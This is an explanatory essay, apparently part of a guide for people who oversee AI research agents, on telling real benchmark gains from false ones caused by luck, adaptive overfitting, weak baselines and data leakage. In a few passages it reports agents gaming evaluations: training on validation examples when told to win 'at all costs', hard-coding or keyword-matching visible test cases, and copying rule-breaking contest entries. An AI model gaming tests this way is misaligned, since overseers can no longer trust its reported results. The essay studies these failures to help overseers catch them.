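Agents that started from a strong speedrun record found much smaller gains. METR gave each agent up to $10,000 for a run and started it from a record of 85.56 seconds, set in March 2026. When a solution appeared to make progress, METR reran it at least 40 times. The reruns confirmed gains of about 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and about 1% for GPT-5.5. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared on retesting. Most individual changes by the two best agents produced gains of between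 0.1% and 0.8%.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a much larger search on a version of the speedrun in which contestants try to reduce the number of training steps, mainly by changing the optimizer. After about 10,000 runs, the best agent needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990.

With an optimized baseline, most real gains from a single change are below 1%, and a 5% gain would justify a check for bugs. Published papers are a less reliable source for such figures, since some speedups claimed for new optimizers have shrunk when other researchers compared those optimizers with well-tuned baselines.

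### How much the change could matter

An overseer can sometimes calculate the largest gain a change could produce. If a program spends 5% of its time loading data, even an instantaneous data loader would cut the running time by only 5%.

One of GPT-5.5's changes in METR's experiment was to stop updating some small groups of parameters during roughly the last 40 steps of a run of about 1,500. Those steps are less than 3% of the total, so even if they took no time, the run would be only about 3% shorter. METR lists the gain as 0.1% to 0.2%. If the agent had attributed a 10% gain to this change, the overseer could have known without running anything that the explanation was wrong, though the gain might still have been real for some other reason.

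Many changes have no such ceiling. Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) includes a table of the times needed to match GPT-2. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic cut the time by about 4%, and doubling the batch size by about 5%. Replacing the training text with the ClimbMix dataset then cut it by 27%. Karpathy had tried other datasets many times, always with worse results, so he had reason to think this one would probably fail too.

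The 27% gain is more believable because better training text could affect everything the model learns. The agent in *autoresearch* is not allowed to change the data, so the same gain from that agent would need a different explanation. The dataset swap also appeared to improve the score from 0.746 to 0.719 bits per byte, but the validation text had changed too, and according to nanochat the two numbers are not comparable.

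Sometimes a gain is real because the *old* program had a bug. An agent system called Station, credited with one of the speedrun records, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for the attention window. According to METR, people had missed this for months. So an overseer who looks for a bug after a large gain should check the baseline as well as the new version.

This is the weakest of the four guides, except where there is a calculation like the one for the last 40 steps. Almost any result can be explained afterwards, and language models are good at writing plausible explanations. An estimate is more useful if the agent writes down the largest gain it expects before running the experiment.

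### Large gains that were real

On 28 October 2026 Brunborg announced that he had cut the speedrun record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. This 83% cut is proportionally larger than all the earlier gains since the start of 2025 combined, and matching it would take about 150 improvements of the median size from that period. Anyone who had fitted a thin-tailed curve to those improvements would have called a cut this large impossible.

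His method gives the model retrieved hints based on *n-grams*, short runs of consecutive pieces of text. The hints plausibly spare the model from learning many common sequences during training.

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each *token*, the unit of text that a model processes. The record program of early 2025 trained about 124 million parameters on 0.73 billion tokens, which required about 540 quadrillion operations. Eight H100s running at their full BF16 speed would need 69 seconds to do this. Faster code alone could not have cut the 2025 method's time to 6.7 seconds, so the new program had to do much less computation. An overseer who knew this would ask what replaced the missing computation, and in particular whether any of the hints came from the validation text, since such a leak could also produce a huge gain.

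A more famous case comes from CASP, a biology contest held every two years in which research groups predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences. The organisers know the shapes from laboratory experiments and keep them secret until the predictions are in. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, emphasise this blind testing and the use of independent assessors.

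DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, entered its AlphaFold system in the CASP protein structure prediction competition in 2018. The essay *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* describes the 2018 result as impressive but within the range academics expected, and the 2020 result as very different. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100 (ZME Science, 2020).

AlphaFold 2 scored close to the limit of the task. The International Union of Crystallography's *DeepMind and CASP14* quotes a note saying that it scored above 90 on about two-thirds of the targets. Above 90, predictions differ from the laboratory structures by about as much as the experimental error. Either an excellent method or access to the answers would produce such scores.

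The organisers worried that DeepMind had cheated, according to a news report quoted by the blogger Hasnain. So Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, set a special challenge using a membrane protein from archaea, an ancient group of microbes. His own team had tried for ten years to determine its structure by X-ray crystallography and had failed. AlphaFold 2 returned a detailed model of a three-part protein with two long helical arms in the middle, and Lupas's team used the model to solve the structure.

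This was a good test because nobody had solved the structure, so no contestant could have obtained it in advance. That might conceivably happen with a structure that a laboratory has solved but not yet published. Lupas's team could still compare the prediction with its own experimental data. The organisers had good reason to be suspicious, but the gain was real.

Like the Bing experiments, both cases suggest that real gains have a heavy-tailed distribution. They don't show how heavy the tail is, because people remember real breakthroughs and nobody has counted the false gains of similar size. False gains do occur near the top of leaderboards. *What Parameter Golf taught us*, by OpenAI, describes a contest to train the best language model that would fit in 16 megabytes, with more than 2,000 submissions. Some entries that broke the guidelines had unusually strong scores, and other contestants'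 agents copied them. OpenAI does not say how many such entries there were.

### When past results stop being a guide

Experience of past gains can quickly become outdated. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

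In late 2025, an overseer might reasonably have decided that any score above 10% must be an error. A year later, that threshold would have flagged the scores of all three models. Even someone who had raised the threshold after seeing the 21% scores might have doubted a result twice as high.

A threshold can also become too lenient as real gains shrink. Someone who learned from the 2024 speedrun records that a 10% gain is normal would have accepted a false 8% gain in 2025 without checking it, even though every real gain that year was smaller.

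Figures for what research agents can achieve probably go out of date fastest. The best agent in Prime Intellect's May experiment needed 2,930 steps, while the best in its later comparison of 18 models, *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, needed 2,726. METR's estimate of 1% to 1.5% also describes models that newer ones have overtaken, so a 3% gain by a current agent on the same task deserves less suspicion than it would if judged by METR's figures.

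Hardware limits are easier to keep current than estimates based on past gains, because an overseer can recalculate them from a new chip's specifications. The best past gains to compare a new result with are those from recent changes of the same kind to the same baseline. This comparison becomes less useful when a stronger model takes over the research, or when the agent is allowed to change something previously fixed, such as the training data. Until new results accumulate, the overseer should allow for a wider range of real gains and rely more on checking large ones than on rejecting them for their size.

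## Gains from luck, repeated selection and weak baselines

A surprising gain may be false even if an overseer checks for bugs and finds none. The agent may have picked the luckiest of many runs, fitted its changes to one test set, or compared its model with a badly set up baseline. These problems tend to produce gains of different sizes, so the size of a gain helps the overseer judge which one to suspect.

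### The best of many useless changes

Suppose an agent tries 100 changes that do nothing, and scores vary between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The average gain is zero, but the agent keeps the best result. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best change appears to gain about 0.75 points. With 1,000 changes, the apparent gain rises to about 0.97 points.

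The winner of a noisy comparison has usually been lucky, so its score tends to fall when someone measures it again. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

The test can be another source of luck. If a model has an even chance of getting each question right, its score on a 100-question test has a standard deviation of 5 points. The last column of the table shows how much the top-scoring of several equally good models would appear to gain on such a test if their mistakes were unrelated.

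| Useless changes tried | Best apparent gain, seed noise of 0.3 points | Best apparent gain, 100-question test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 16.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.16 | 19.3 |

Trying ten times as many changes adds only about 0.2 points in the middle column. A useless change would gain 1.5 points over an accurately measured baseline about once in 3.5 million attempts. Luck could easily explain a gain of 0.8 points after a night's work, but not, realistically, a gain of 4. To judge the smaller gain, the overseer has to know how many changes the agent tried, but some AI research systems report only their best runs.

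Luck can explain much larger gains when the noise is larger. The fake-image detector described earlier had a standard deviation of 6.7 points across three seeds. With that much noise, the best of 100 useless changes would appear to gain about 17 points.

A keep-or-revert loop makes luck look like steady progress. If it tries 100 useless changes, it will still keep about four on average, because some will beat the best score so far by luck, and each of those scores becomes the new one to beat. An unlucky baseline run also makes every change look better than it is.

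The winner's curse also inflates the measured gains of useful changes. Suppose the true effects of the 100 changes vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and the seed noise is still 0.3. The change with the highest score will appear to gain about 0.79 points, of which only about 0.08 will be real.

Training the model again with new seeds does little about a lucky test set, because the new model answers the same questions.

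### How scores reveal the test answers

An agent that uses each score to decide what to try next gains information about the particular examples in the test set. Over many attempts, it may adapt to their quirks as well as select a lucky result. Researchers call this adaptation *adaptive overfitting*.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an extreme case on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Kaggle divides each hidden test set in two. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, while their scores on the private part decide the final ranking.

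Suppose the public part has 4,000 yes-or-no questions. A contestant submits 1,000 lists of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes the majority answer among them for each question. Each kept list is right slightly more than half the time on the public questions, and the vote adds up these small advantages. By a rough calculation, the combined list would score about 61% on the public part and 50% on the private part. The best single list would score only about 52.6% on the public part, so most of the false gain comes from combining the kept lists.

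Blum and Hardt's remedy, the *Ladder*, publishes a new, rounded score only if a submission beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.01, the contestant can receive only about 100 new scores, however many submissions they make. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best published score grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions. Under their attack, the error of Kaggle's ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of that number.

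They also tried the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the rankings barely changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the trial shows only that the Ladder does little harm in normal use.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a *reusable holdout*, in which the analyst can access the held-out data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. The algorithm compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the scores are close. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget.

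To show the danger of reusing held-out data, Dwork and colleagues generated random data with 10,000 attributes per example and labels chosen by coin flip. They used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It appeared to be more than 63% accurate on the held-out data, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The same procedure did not overfit with Thresholdout. When Dwork and colleagues gave 20 of the attributes a weak real connection to the label, the procedure with Thresholdout still found a good classifier.

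### The Kaggle study

Real contestants seem to overfit much less than these examples suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Contestants could adapt to the public scores but didn't see the private ones until the contest ended, so a public score well above the private one would be a sign of overfitting.

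The two scores were usually close. In the 34 contests that used accuracy as the metric, the average difference was mostly within 2 points of zero, and it was negative as often as positive. Five contests had larger differences. In one, the public and private examples came from different distributions, and the other four had very small test sets. One of these four had 90 public examples, and another drew all its data from seven people.

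Overfitting should be worst among the best public scores, so Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the top 10% of submissions. In the four largest contests scored by accuracy, the public score was noticeably too high in only one, by about 1 point. Statistical tests found more differences than chance would produce, especially near the top, so there was probably some mild overfitting. But up to 35,000 submissions to a single contest did not produce a large false gain.

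Other evidence supports this. For years, researchers tested models on *ImageNet*, a collection of labelled photographs. According to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), the ranking of models hardly changed when researchers tested them on new photographs. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), Schneider, Bischl and Feurer studied programs that automatically search for good training settings and found no overfitting of this kind in about 60% of runs.

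This has several plausible explanations. Contestants were trying to build good models, and successive versions of a model make many of the same mistakes, which leaves less room for luck. Blum and Hardt add that someone who uses the test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old one is in effect following the Ladder algorithm.

Roelofs and colleagues suggest a test set of at least 10,000 examples. That is sensible for ordinary work, but a set that size can still be overfit, as the 10,000-example held-out set was in Dwork and colleagues' experiment.

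### Do the Kaggle results apply to agents?

In the photo contest, 200 teams made 1,830 submissions, or about nine each. A single agent can make far more attempts. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) analyses 10,000 experiments run by language-model agents.

The most direct test is in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026). Claude agents tried to improve models on eight datasets, with up to several hundred attempts each. The agents saw only each model's validation score. Scores on a separate held-out set rose along with the validation scores, with no sign of overfitting.

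Their explanation is that good training strategies are short. After each improvement, another model condensed the agent's strategy into at most 32 tokens, too few to hold much about the quirks of thousands of validation examples. A fresh agent then tried to reproduce the result from this summary and the training data alone. It came within 5% of the original score or beat it in 38 of 41 cases.

In a second experiment, the agents were told only whether each new model was the best so far. They did as well as the agents that saw full scores. With 5,000 validation examples, 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, it can be proved that the final validation accuracy is, with high probability, within 4.7 points of the true accuracy. Bertran and colleagues observed gaps of at most 1.9 points in these runs.

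When the agents could read the validation examples and were told to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs", many of them trained on those examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. Fresh agents working from a short description could not reproduce these false gains.

Some of the overfitting previously reported in agents may really have been the winner's curse. Researchers had found that agents working on old Kaggle contests peaked and then got worse as the search went on. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the decline with agents that chose their own validation examples and reported their own scores, a setup in which a solution could win because of a lucky split.

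Hambardzumyan and colleagues then scored every solution on the same hidden examples, outside the agent's control. After 72 hours, the agents outranked 76.0% of human contestants on average, compared with 56.3% without this fixed evaluation, and their performance no longer declined. Choosing the final solution on unused examples made little further difference, so the agents had apparently not overfitted to the hidden examples. The researchers warn that agents might overfit with more computing power.

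In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents from written requirements, for tasks such as translating scientific PDFs. In 11 of 50 runs, the finished agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible examples, but these 11 agents averaged 9.9 on unseen tests.

That gap may reflect incomplete solutions as well as overfitting. Each task had only two visible examples, and the unseen tests deliberately covered requirements that those examples left out, so an agent could fail because it had built only part of what the customer asked for. At least one agent wrote the two visible cases directly into its code.

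Another part of *AgentSWE* gives a fairer comparison, with visible and unseen cases drawn from the same pool. The coding agents had to improve a working agent, and the chosen versions gained 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on the unseen ones. In the most extreme example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 59.4 points on visible cases and lost 15.1 on unseen ones. Its code looked for keywords and applied instructions written for the kinds of task in the visible cases.

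These visible sets were small, averaging 22 cases per task. If ten equally good versions each had an even chance of passing each of 22 cases, the best would appear to gain about 16 points by luck alone. The winner's curse could therefore account for much of the 13.1 points. It can't account for all of them, because Wang and colleagues found code fitted to the visible cases in 14 of the 25 runs.

The studies suggest that the number of attempts matters less than the size of the test set and whether the agent can see the examples in it. An agent that sees only its scores on thousands of hidden examples will probably overfit by a point or two at most. If it can read a few dozen test examples, a gain of 10 or even 50 points may be worthless.

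The effect of making thousands of attempts on one test set is still partly unknown, since Bertran and colleagues stopped at several hundred. If an agent keeps searching in the same way, going from 300 attempts to 10,000 increases the best attempt's expected gain from luck by only about a third. This estimate would no longer hold if a more capable agent learned to extract information from the scores, as Blum and Hardt's imaginary contestant does.

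### Weak baselines

A baseline that is too low makes any gain over it look larger. The new model may be sound and its score correct, but it is a mistake to credit the new method with an improvement that the old method could also have achieved.

Research on optimizers shows how much a weak baseline can inflate a gain. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models, and many papers claim that a new optimizer trains models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that several of these papers compared their optimizer with AdamW at a poorly chosen learning rate, the setting that controls how far each update moves the model's weights. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast.

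Wen and colleagues then compared AdamW with ten alternatives. They tuned each optimizer one setting at a time, repeating until nothing improved. Using the same settings for all of them would have been unfair, because even similar optimizers can need very different ones. For example, AdamW worked best with a weight decay (a setting that shrinks the weights during training) of about 0.1, and the optimizer Lion with about 0.6.

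No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as the well-tuned AdamW, and the advantage shrank as models grew, to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. So some new optimizers are faster, but by much less than their inventors claimed. An agent that tests its ideas on small models could easily overestimate how much they would help a large one.

A fair baseline is not always obvious. Another research group ran a similar comparison at about the same time and ranked some optimizers differently. Wen and colleagues think this was largely because the other group used smaller batches, which suit different optimizers.

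A research agent can create a weak baseline unintentionally. Suppose it tries 50 settings for its new method and runs the old method once. Even if the settings make no difference, it is comparing the best of 50 runs with a single run, and with seed noise of 0.3 points the new method will appear to lead by about 0.67 points on average. If the settings do matter, the false advantage can be much larger.

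A baseline can also look weak because a good model was measured badly. In 2025, several widely shared papers reported that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, greatly improved mathematical reasoning even with very little training data or with random rewards. For seven of these papers, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, compared the reported score for the model before reinforcement learning with the developer's official figure or a standardised evaluation.

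In most of the papers, the starting score was much too low. One reported 49% for a model that scored about 64% in a standardised evaluation. In quite a few cases, the model's score after training was lower than its correctly measured score before training.

The differences can come from details such as the wording of the prompt, the limit on answer length or the code that extracts the final answer. If a model solves a problem but writes the answer in an unexpected format, the harness marks it wrong. Training may then teach the model the expected format, which raises the score even if the model's reasoning has not improved.

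This doesn't prove that the training had no effect. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not test the trained models with the better evaluation, which might have raised their scores too. The papers had therefore not shown how large their gains were, but some may be real. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) later studied when such surprising results hold and linked this to how well the original model already suits the task.

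Both studies suggest that an overseer who sees a large gain should rerun the baseline in the same harness as the new model, with a similar amount of tuning. If the baseline then catches up, searching the new code for bugs would have found nothing.

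## Data leakage in research pipelines and competitions

Rerunning the baseline won't expose a leak that affects both the baseline and the new model. Both scores will be too high, and the model that makes better use of the leaked information about the test answers will look better.

*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target (the quantity a model has to predict) that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". Legitimacy depends on how people will use the model, so the same column of data can be a leak in one project and a proper input in another. The actual departure time was a leak in the flight-delay experiment, but a model that predicts landing time after take-off could properly use it.

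Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009), in *Medical Data Mining*, say that when a prediction supports a decision made at a particular time, the model may use only what people knew then. This rule is harder to follow than it sounds because databases change. Some of the researchers had built a model at IBM that used records up to a fixed date to predict which companies would buy IBM products in the following year. They later added text from the companies' websites, which appeared to be very useful. But they had only the current websites, and companies that had already bought an IBM product such as Websphere often named it there. The researchers deleted the obvious product names by hand and acknowledged that subtler leakage might remain.

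### Eight types of leak

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sort leaks into three groups and eight types.

| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data not separated | No test set | A researcher scores a model on the patients it learned from |
| Training and test data not separated | Preprocessing on all the data | A researcher fills in missing values in the training and test data together |
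| Training and test data not separated | Feature selection on all the data | A researcher keeps the genes that best predict a disease, judging them partly on the test patients |
| Training and test data not separated | Duplicates | The same X-ray is in both sets |
| Illegitimate inputs | Illegitimate inputs | A model predicts high blood pressure from prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs |
| Test data unlike the cases of interest | Temporal leakage | A model learns from 2010 data and is then tested on events from 2005 |
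| Test data unlike the cases of interest | Dependent examples | Images from one patient are in both sets, but the researcher claims that the model works on new patients |
| Test data unlike the cases of interest | Sampling bias | A test of an autism model leaves out the borderline cases |

Sampling bias does not quite fit Kaufman and colleagues' definition of leakage. Leaving out borderline cases makes the test easier but gives the model no information about the answers. Kapoor and Narayanan count sampling bias as leakage because it also inflates scores, though they acknowledge that earlier writers did not.

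Scientists usually have the whole dataset while they build a model, whereas contest organisers withhold the test answers. A research agent can be in either position. If it can't access the test data, it can't use them to select features or fill in missing values. Hiding the test data doesn't prevent leakage through an illegitimate input, however, because the hidden examples contain that input too.

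Kapoor and Narayanan also collected reviews in which researchers looked for such errors in their own fields. The project's Princeton University web page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, lists 41 of these reviews. Its latest count, from May 2024, is 648 affected papers in 30 fields. Nearly a quarter of those papers come from one review of legal research, which found problems in 156 of the 171 papers it examined.

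The total is imprecise because reviewers can disagree about which papers count as affected. An earlier version of the study, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), counted all 62 papers in a review of radiology research, but the current list includes only 16 of them. Kapoor and Narayanan regard their total as a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

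These reviews give some idea of how common errors are before anyone has seen a score. Twenty of them state how many papers they examined, and together they found problems in 560 of 1,014 papers (55%). The earlier example assumed that 5% of experiments contain an error. At 55%, the chance that the example's 3-point gain came from an error would rise from 31% to 91%.

That is probably too pessimistic for most work, because people tend to review a field when they already suspect a problem. The calculation also assumes that errors usually have large effects, but many leaks don't.

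### How random numbers can look predictive

Choosing features on all the data is an easy mistake to make because it seems like routine preparation. *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, 2009) illustrates how badly it can mislead with a well-known example of 50 people in two equal groups and 5,000 measurements of each person. The measurements are random numbers unrelated to the groups, so any classifier that uses them will be wrong half the time on new people.

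An analyst first picks the 100 measurements that correlate most strongly with group membership among all 50 people, then tests a classifier by *cross-validation*. This means dividing the people into, say, five parts, training on four, testing on the fifth, and repeating until each part has served as the test. In the textbook's simulations, the average error rate is 3%.

A rough calculation shows why. With 50 people, the chance correlation between one random measurement and the groups has a standard deviation of about 0.14. The strongest 100 of the 5,000 correlations will average about 0.38 in absolute value. The analyst calculated them from everyone, including the people in each test part, so on average they hold there too.

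One measurement with a correlation of 0.38 predicts a person's group poorly, but the errors of 100 such measurements largely cancel. If each measurement gets a positive score when it favours one group and a negative score when it favours the other, with larger scores for more extreme values, a typical person's total will be about four standard deviations on the correct side of zero. The classifier will therefore hardly ever be wrong about these 50 people, although it will do no better than chance on anyone else.

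This is the winner's curse again, with the analyst selecting lucky measurements instead of lucky runs. The analyst can fix this by choosing the measurements afresh in each round of cross-validation, using only the people in the training parts. The chosen measurements are then unrelated to the test people's groups, and the error rate returns to about 50%.

### How much leaks change scores

Real data contain some signal, so a leak has less room to raise the score. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) deliberately added leaks to programs that use brain scans to predict a person's age, score on a reasoning test and extent of attention problems. The scans measure how strongly activity in different brain regions is connected.

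The table gives results for one dataset of about 400 to 600 young people. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual values, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Each row after the first gives the change in score that one leak caused.

| | Attention problems | Reasoning | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation without leaks | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Features chosen on all the data | +0.47 | +0.17 | +0.03 |
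| 20% of participants duplicated | +0.28 | +0.14 | +0.04 |
| Relatives in both training and test data | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Background variables adjusted for on all the data | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

Leaked feature selection made attention problems look moderately predictable from brain scans that gave no useful information about them. The same mistake hardly changed the result for age, probably because the scans contain so much information about age that feature selection finds good features even without the leak.

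Splitting relatives between the training and test data made little difference, even though relatives have similar brains. Most people in this dataset had no family member in it, so Rosenblatt and colleagues repeated the experiment with 563 pairs of twins from another dataset. Ignoring family connections when splitting the twin data raised the correlations by only 0.02 to 0.04.

The last row shows a leak that lowers the score. Researchers often subtract the effects of background variables before making a prediction. When Rosenblatt and colleagues subtracted them from the training and test data together, all three correlations fell.

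The effect of a leak also depends on sample size. Across the study's four datasets, leaked feature selection raised correlations by between 0.03 and 0.52, and it had the least effect in the largest dataset, which had nearly 8,000 people. In small samples, even the direction of a leak's effect can be unpredictable. When Rosenblatt and colleagues drew samples of 100 people from that dataset, the leak between relatives changed the correlation for reasoning by between −0.34 and +0.25.

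Many leaks therefore never produce an implausible result. A rise from 0.80 to 0.83 looks like ordinary progress. Even the correlation of 0.48 for attention problems is suspicious mainly to someone who has also seen the result without leakage, 0.01, and a researcher who had run only the leaky program would not have seen it.

A keep-or-revert loop can also preserve leaks like these. Suppose the program selected its features using all the data from the start, and an agent later corrects the mistake. The correlation for attention problems would fall from 0.48 to 0.01, so the loop would revert the correction.

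### Near-perfect predictions of premature birth

In other cases, the size of the score was a good warning of leakage. In 2008, researchers published recordings of electrical activity in the uterus from 300 pregnancies, 38 of which ended in premature birth. Many later studies used the recordings to predict premature birth and reported almost perfect results, although doctors still find it hard to predict.

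Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, found 24 machine-learning studies of these recordings and judged only three sound. They suspected an error in how 11 of the others used *oversampling*, a common technique for data in which one outcome is rare. The usual method creates artificial examples of the rare outcome by blending similar real ones, so the model sees both outcomes about equally often.

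Oversampling is harmless if it uses only the training data. If researchers oversample before they split the data, the artificial examples, which are blended from real recordings, carry information between the training and test data. Matching the 262 births at term takes 224 artificial premature examples on top of the 38 real ones, so about 85% of the "premature" examples are artificial. A random split then puts many blends in the test data and the recordings they came from in the training data. The model can score well by recognising near-copies of its training examples.

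Vandewiele and colleagues rebuilt all 11 studies, filling in missing details as favourably as they could. According to *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023), they concluded that oversampling before splitting the data was the most likely cause of the high scores. A reviewer of their paper called the errors quite obvious, but several of the studies had passed peer review at prominent journals.

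A simple test of individual features would have shown how unlikely the results were. Vandewiele and colleagues ran this test on a few thousand features of the recordings, using the *AUC*, the ranking metric from the flight experiment. The best features scored between about 0.6 and 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. Combining features can raise the score, but a jump to nearly 1 needs an explanation.

The three methodologically sound studies had modest results. One raised the AUC from 0.57 to 0.60 by adding a new feature. Another reached 89% accuracy, but always predicting a birth at term would have reached 86% on the recordings that study selected.

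Still, a high score on this problem isn't necessarily false. *Combination of Feature Selection and Resampling Methods to Predict Preterm Birth*, a later paper, reports an AUC of about 0.94 with the data split before resampling. The researchers used 326 recordings, 51 of them from premature births, and searched for the best subset of features. Someone checking the result would want to know whether that search used any of the test recordings, because splitting the data before resampling doesn't prevent leakage through feature selection.

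An overseer can sometimes find this kind of error by arithmetic, without running any code. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores* proposes checking whether published scores are possible for the stated number of cases. Suppose a paper reports that its model detected 99% of the 38 premature births. Missing one birth would give 97.4% and missing none would give 100%, so 99% is impossible if the score comes from a single count of real cases. The test data may have contained artificial ones. The check takes more work when a paper averages scores over cross-validation rounds, because more values are possible.

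### Leaks in civil-war prediction

In political science, several papers reported that complex machine-learning models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, an older statistical method that gives each input a single weight. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 papers on the subject with public code and data. They found leaks in four, the only four that claimed the complex models were better.

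Three of the four errors came from one dataset. Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) filled in missing values in their training and test data together. More than 95% of the test values were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no test values. The program that filled in the gaps used the outcome of every test case, war or peace, to choose the values, so the inputs contained information about the answers.

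The complex models benefited more than logistic regression. For example, the program gave countries at peace very similar values for agricultural exports. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, can learn that values in a narrow range mean peace. Logistic regression can learn only that higher values make war more likely or less likely.

Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) then reused the first paper's filled-in data, so their results were affected by the same leak. The table compares the three papers' AUCs with Kapoor and Narayanan's corrected figures.

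| Paper | Best complex model, as published | Same model, corrected | Best logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The fourth paper, by Aaron Kaufman and colleagues (2019), included inputs that were close substitutes for the outcome. It also used a weak baseline that always predicted peace and was right 86.1% of the time. Kapoor and Narayanan tried a baseline that predicts each country will have the same outcome as the year before. It was right 97.5% of the time, and none of the corrected models beat it.

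An AUC of 0.94 is high but not impossible, and the leaks were hard to find. Two published critiques of the first paper missed its leak. Kapoor and Narayanan write that nobody could have caught any of the four errors by reading the papers alone.

Kapoor and Narayanan also ran a simulation, which suggests that tracking accuracy as data is removed is a better test for leakage than looking at one score. They created 2,000 artificial cases, half of them wars, with a single input that averaged one standard deviation higher for wars. Even with complete data, no classifier could be right more than about 69% of the time. With 95% of the values missing, a sound classifier would be right about 51% of the time, barely better than guessing. They deleted more and more of the values and filled them in with the leaky method. The measured accuracy rose as the real information disappeared, which couldn't happen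 without a leak.

In this field, being suspicious of the most impressive claims would have been a good way to find leaks. A third of the papers contained leaks, including every paper that claimed a large advantage for complex models. The flight experiment showed the same pattern.

### When only part of a gain is false

New programs for judging the quality of photographs and videos usually improve on earlier ones by small amounts. Götz-Hahn, Hosu and Saupe (2022), in *Critical analysis on the reproducibility of visual quality assessment using deep features*, investigated five papers that reported much larger improvements. Saupe was an author of one of the five. The three researchers could not reproduce any of the papers' results and traced most of the problems to data leakage.

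The earliest of the five described a program called DeepBIQ. Its developers took a neural network that recognised objects in photographs, trained it further to judge photo quality, and then used its internal calculations as inputs to a second, simpler model. The second model had a separate test set, so a check of that step alone would have found nothing wrong, but the network had already learned from some of the test photographs during its extra training.

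On one set of photographs, the best earlier program's scores had a correlation of 0.68 with people's ratings, and DeepBIQ's developers reported 0.89. Without the leak, Götz-Hahn and colleagues measured 0.76. The jump of 0.21 was a sign of an error, but the corrected score was still 0.08 above the earlier best. Rejecting the method because of the leak could have meant discarding a real improvement.

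Two related papers on video both reported a score of 0.85, up from an earlier best of 0.78. The corrected scores were 0.67 and 0.63, both below the earlier best. The reported gains were much smaller than DeepBIQ's, so the size of a gain was a poor guide to how much of it was real.

Götz-Hahn and colleagues also worry that a journal may reject an honest paper by other researchers because its small improvement falls short of a false record.

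### Leaks in contest data

Contests are better protected against leaks in the researcher's own code, because the organisers hold the test answers. But if the organisers' data contain a leak, the test data usually contain it too, and a contestant who exploits it will do well on both the training and test data.

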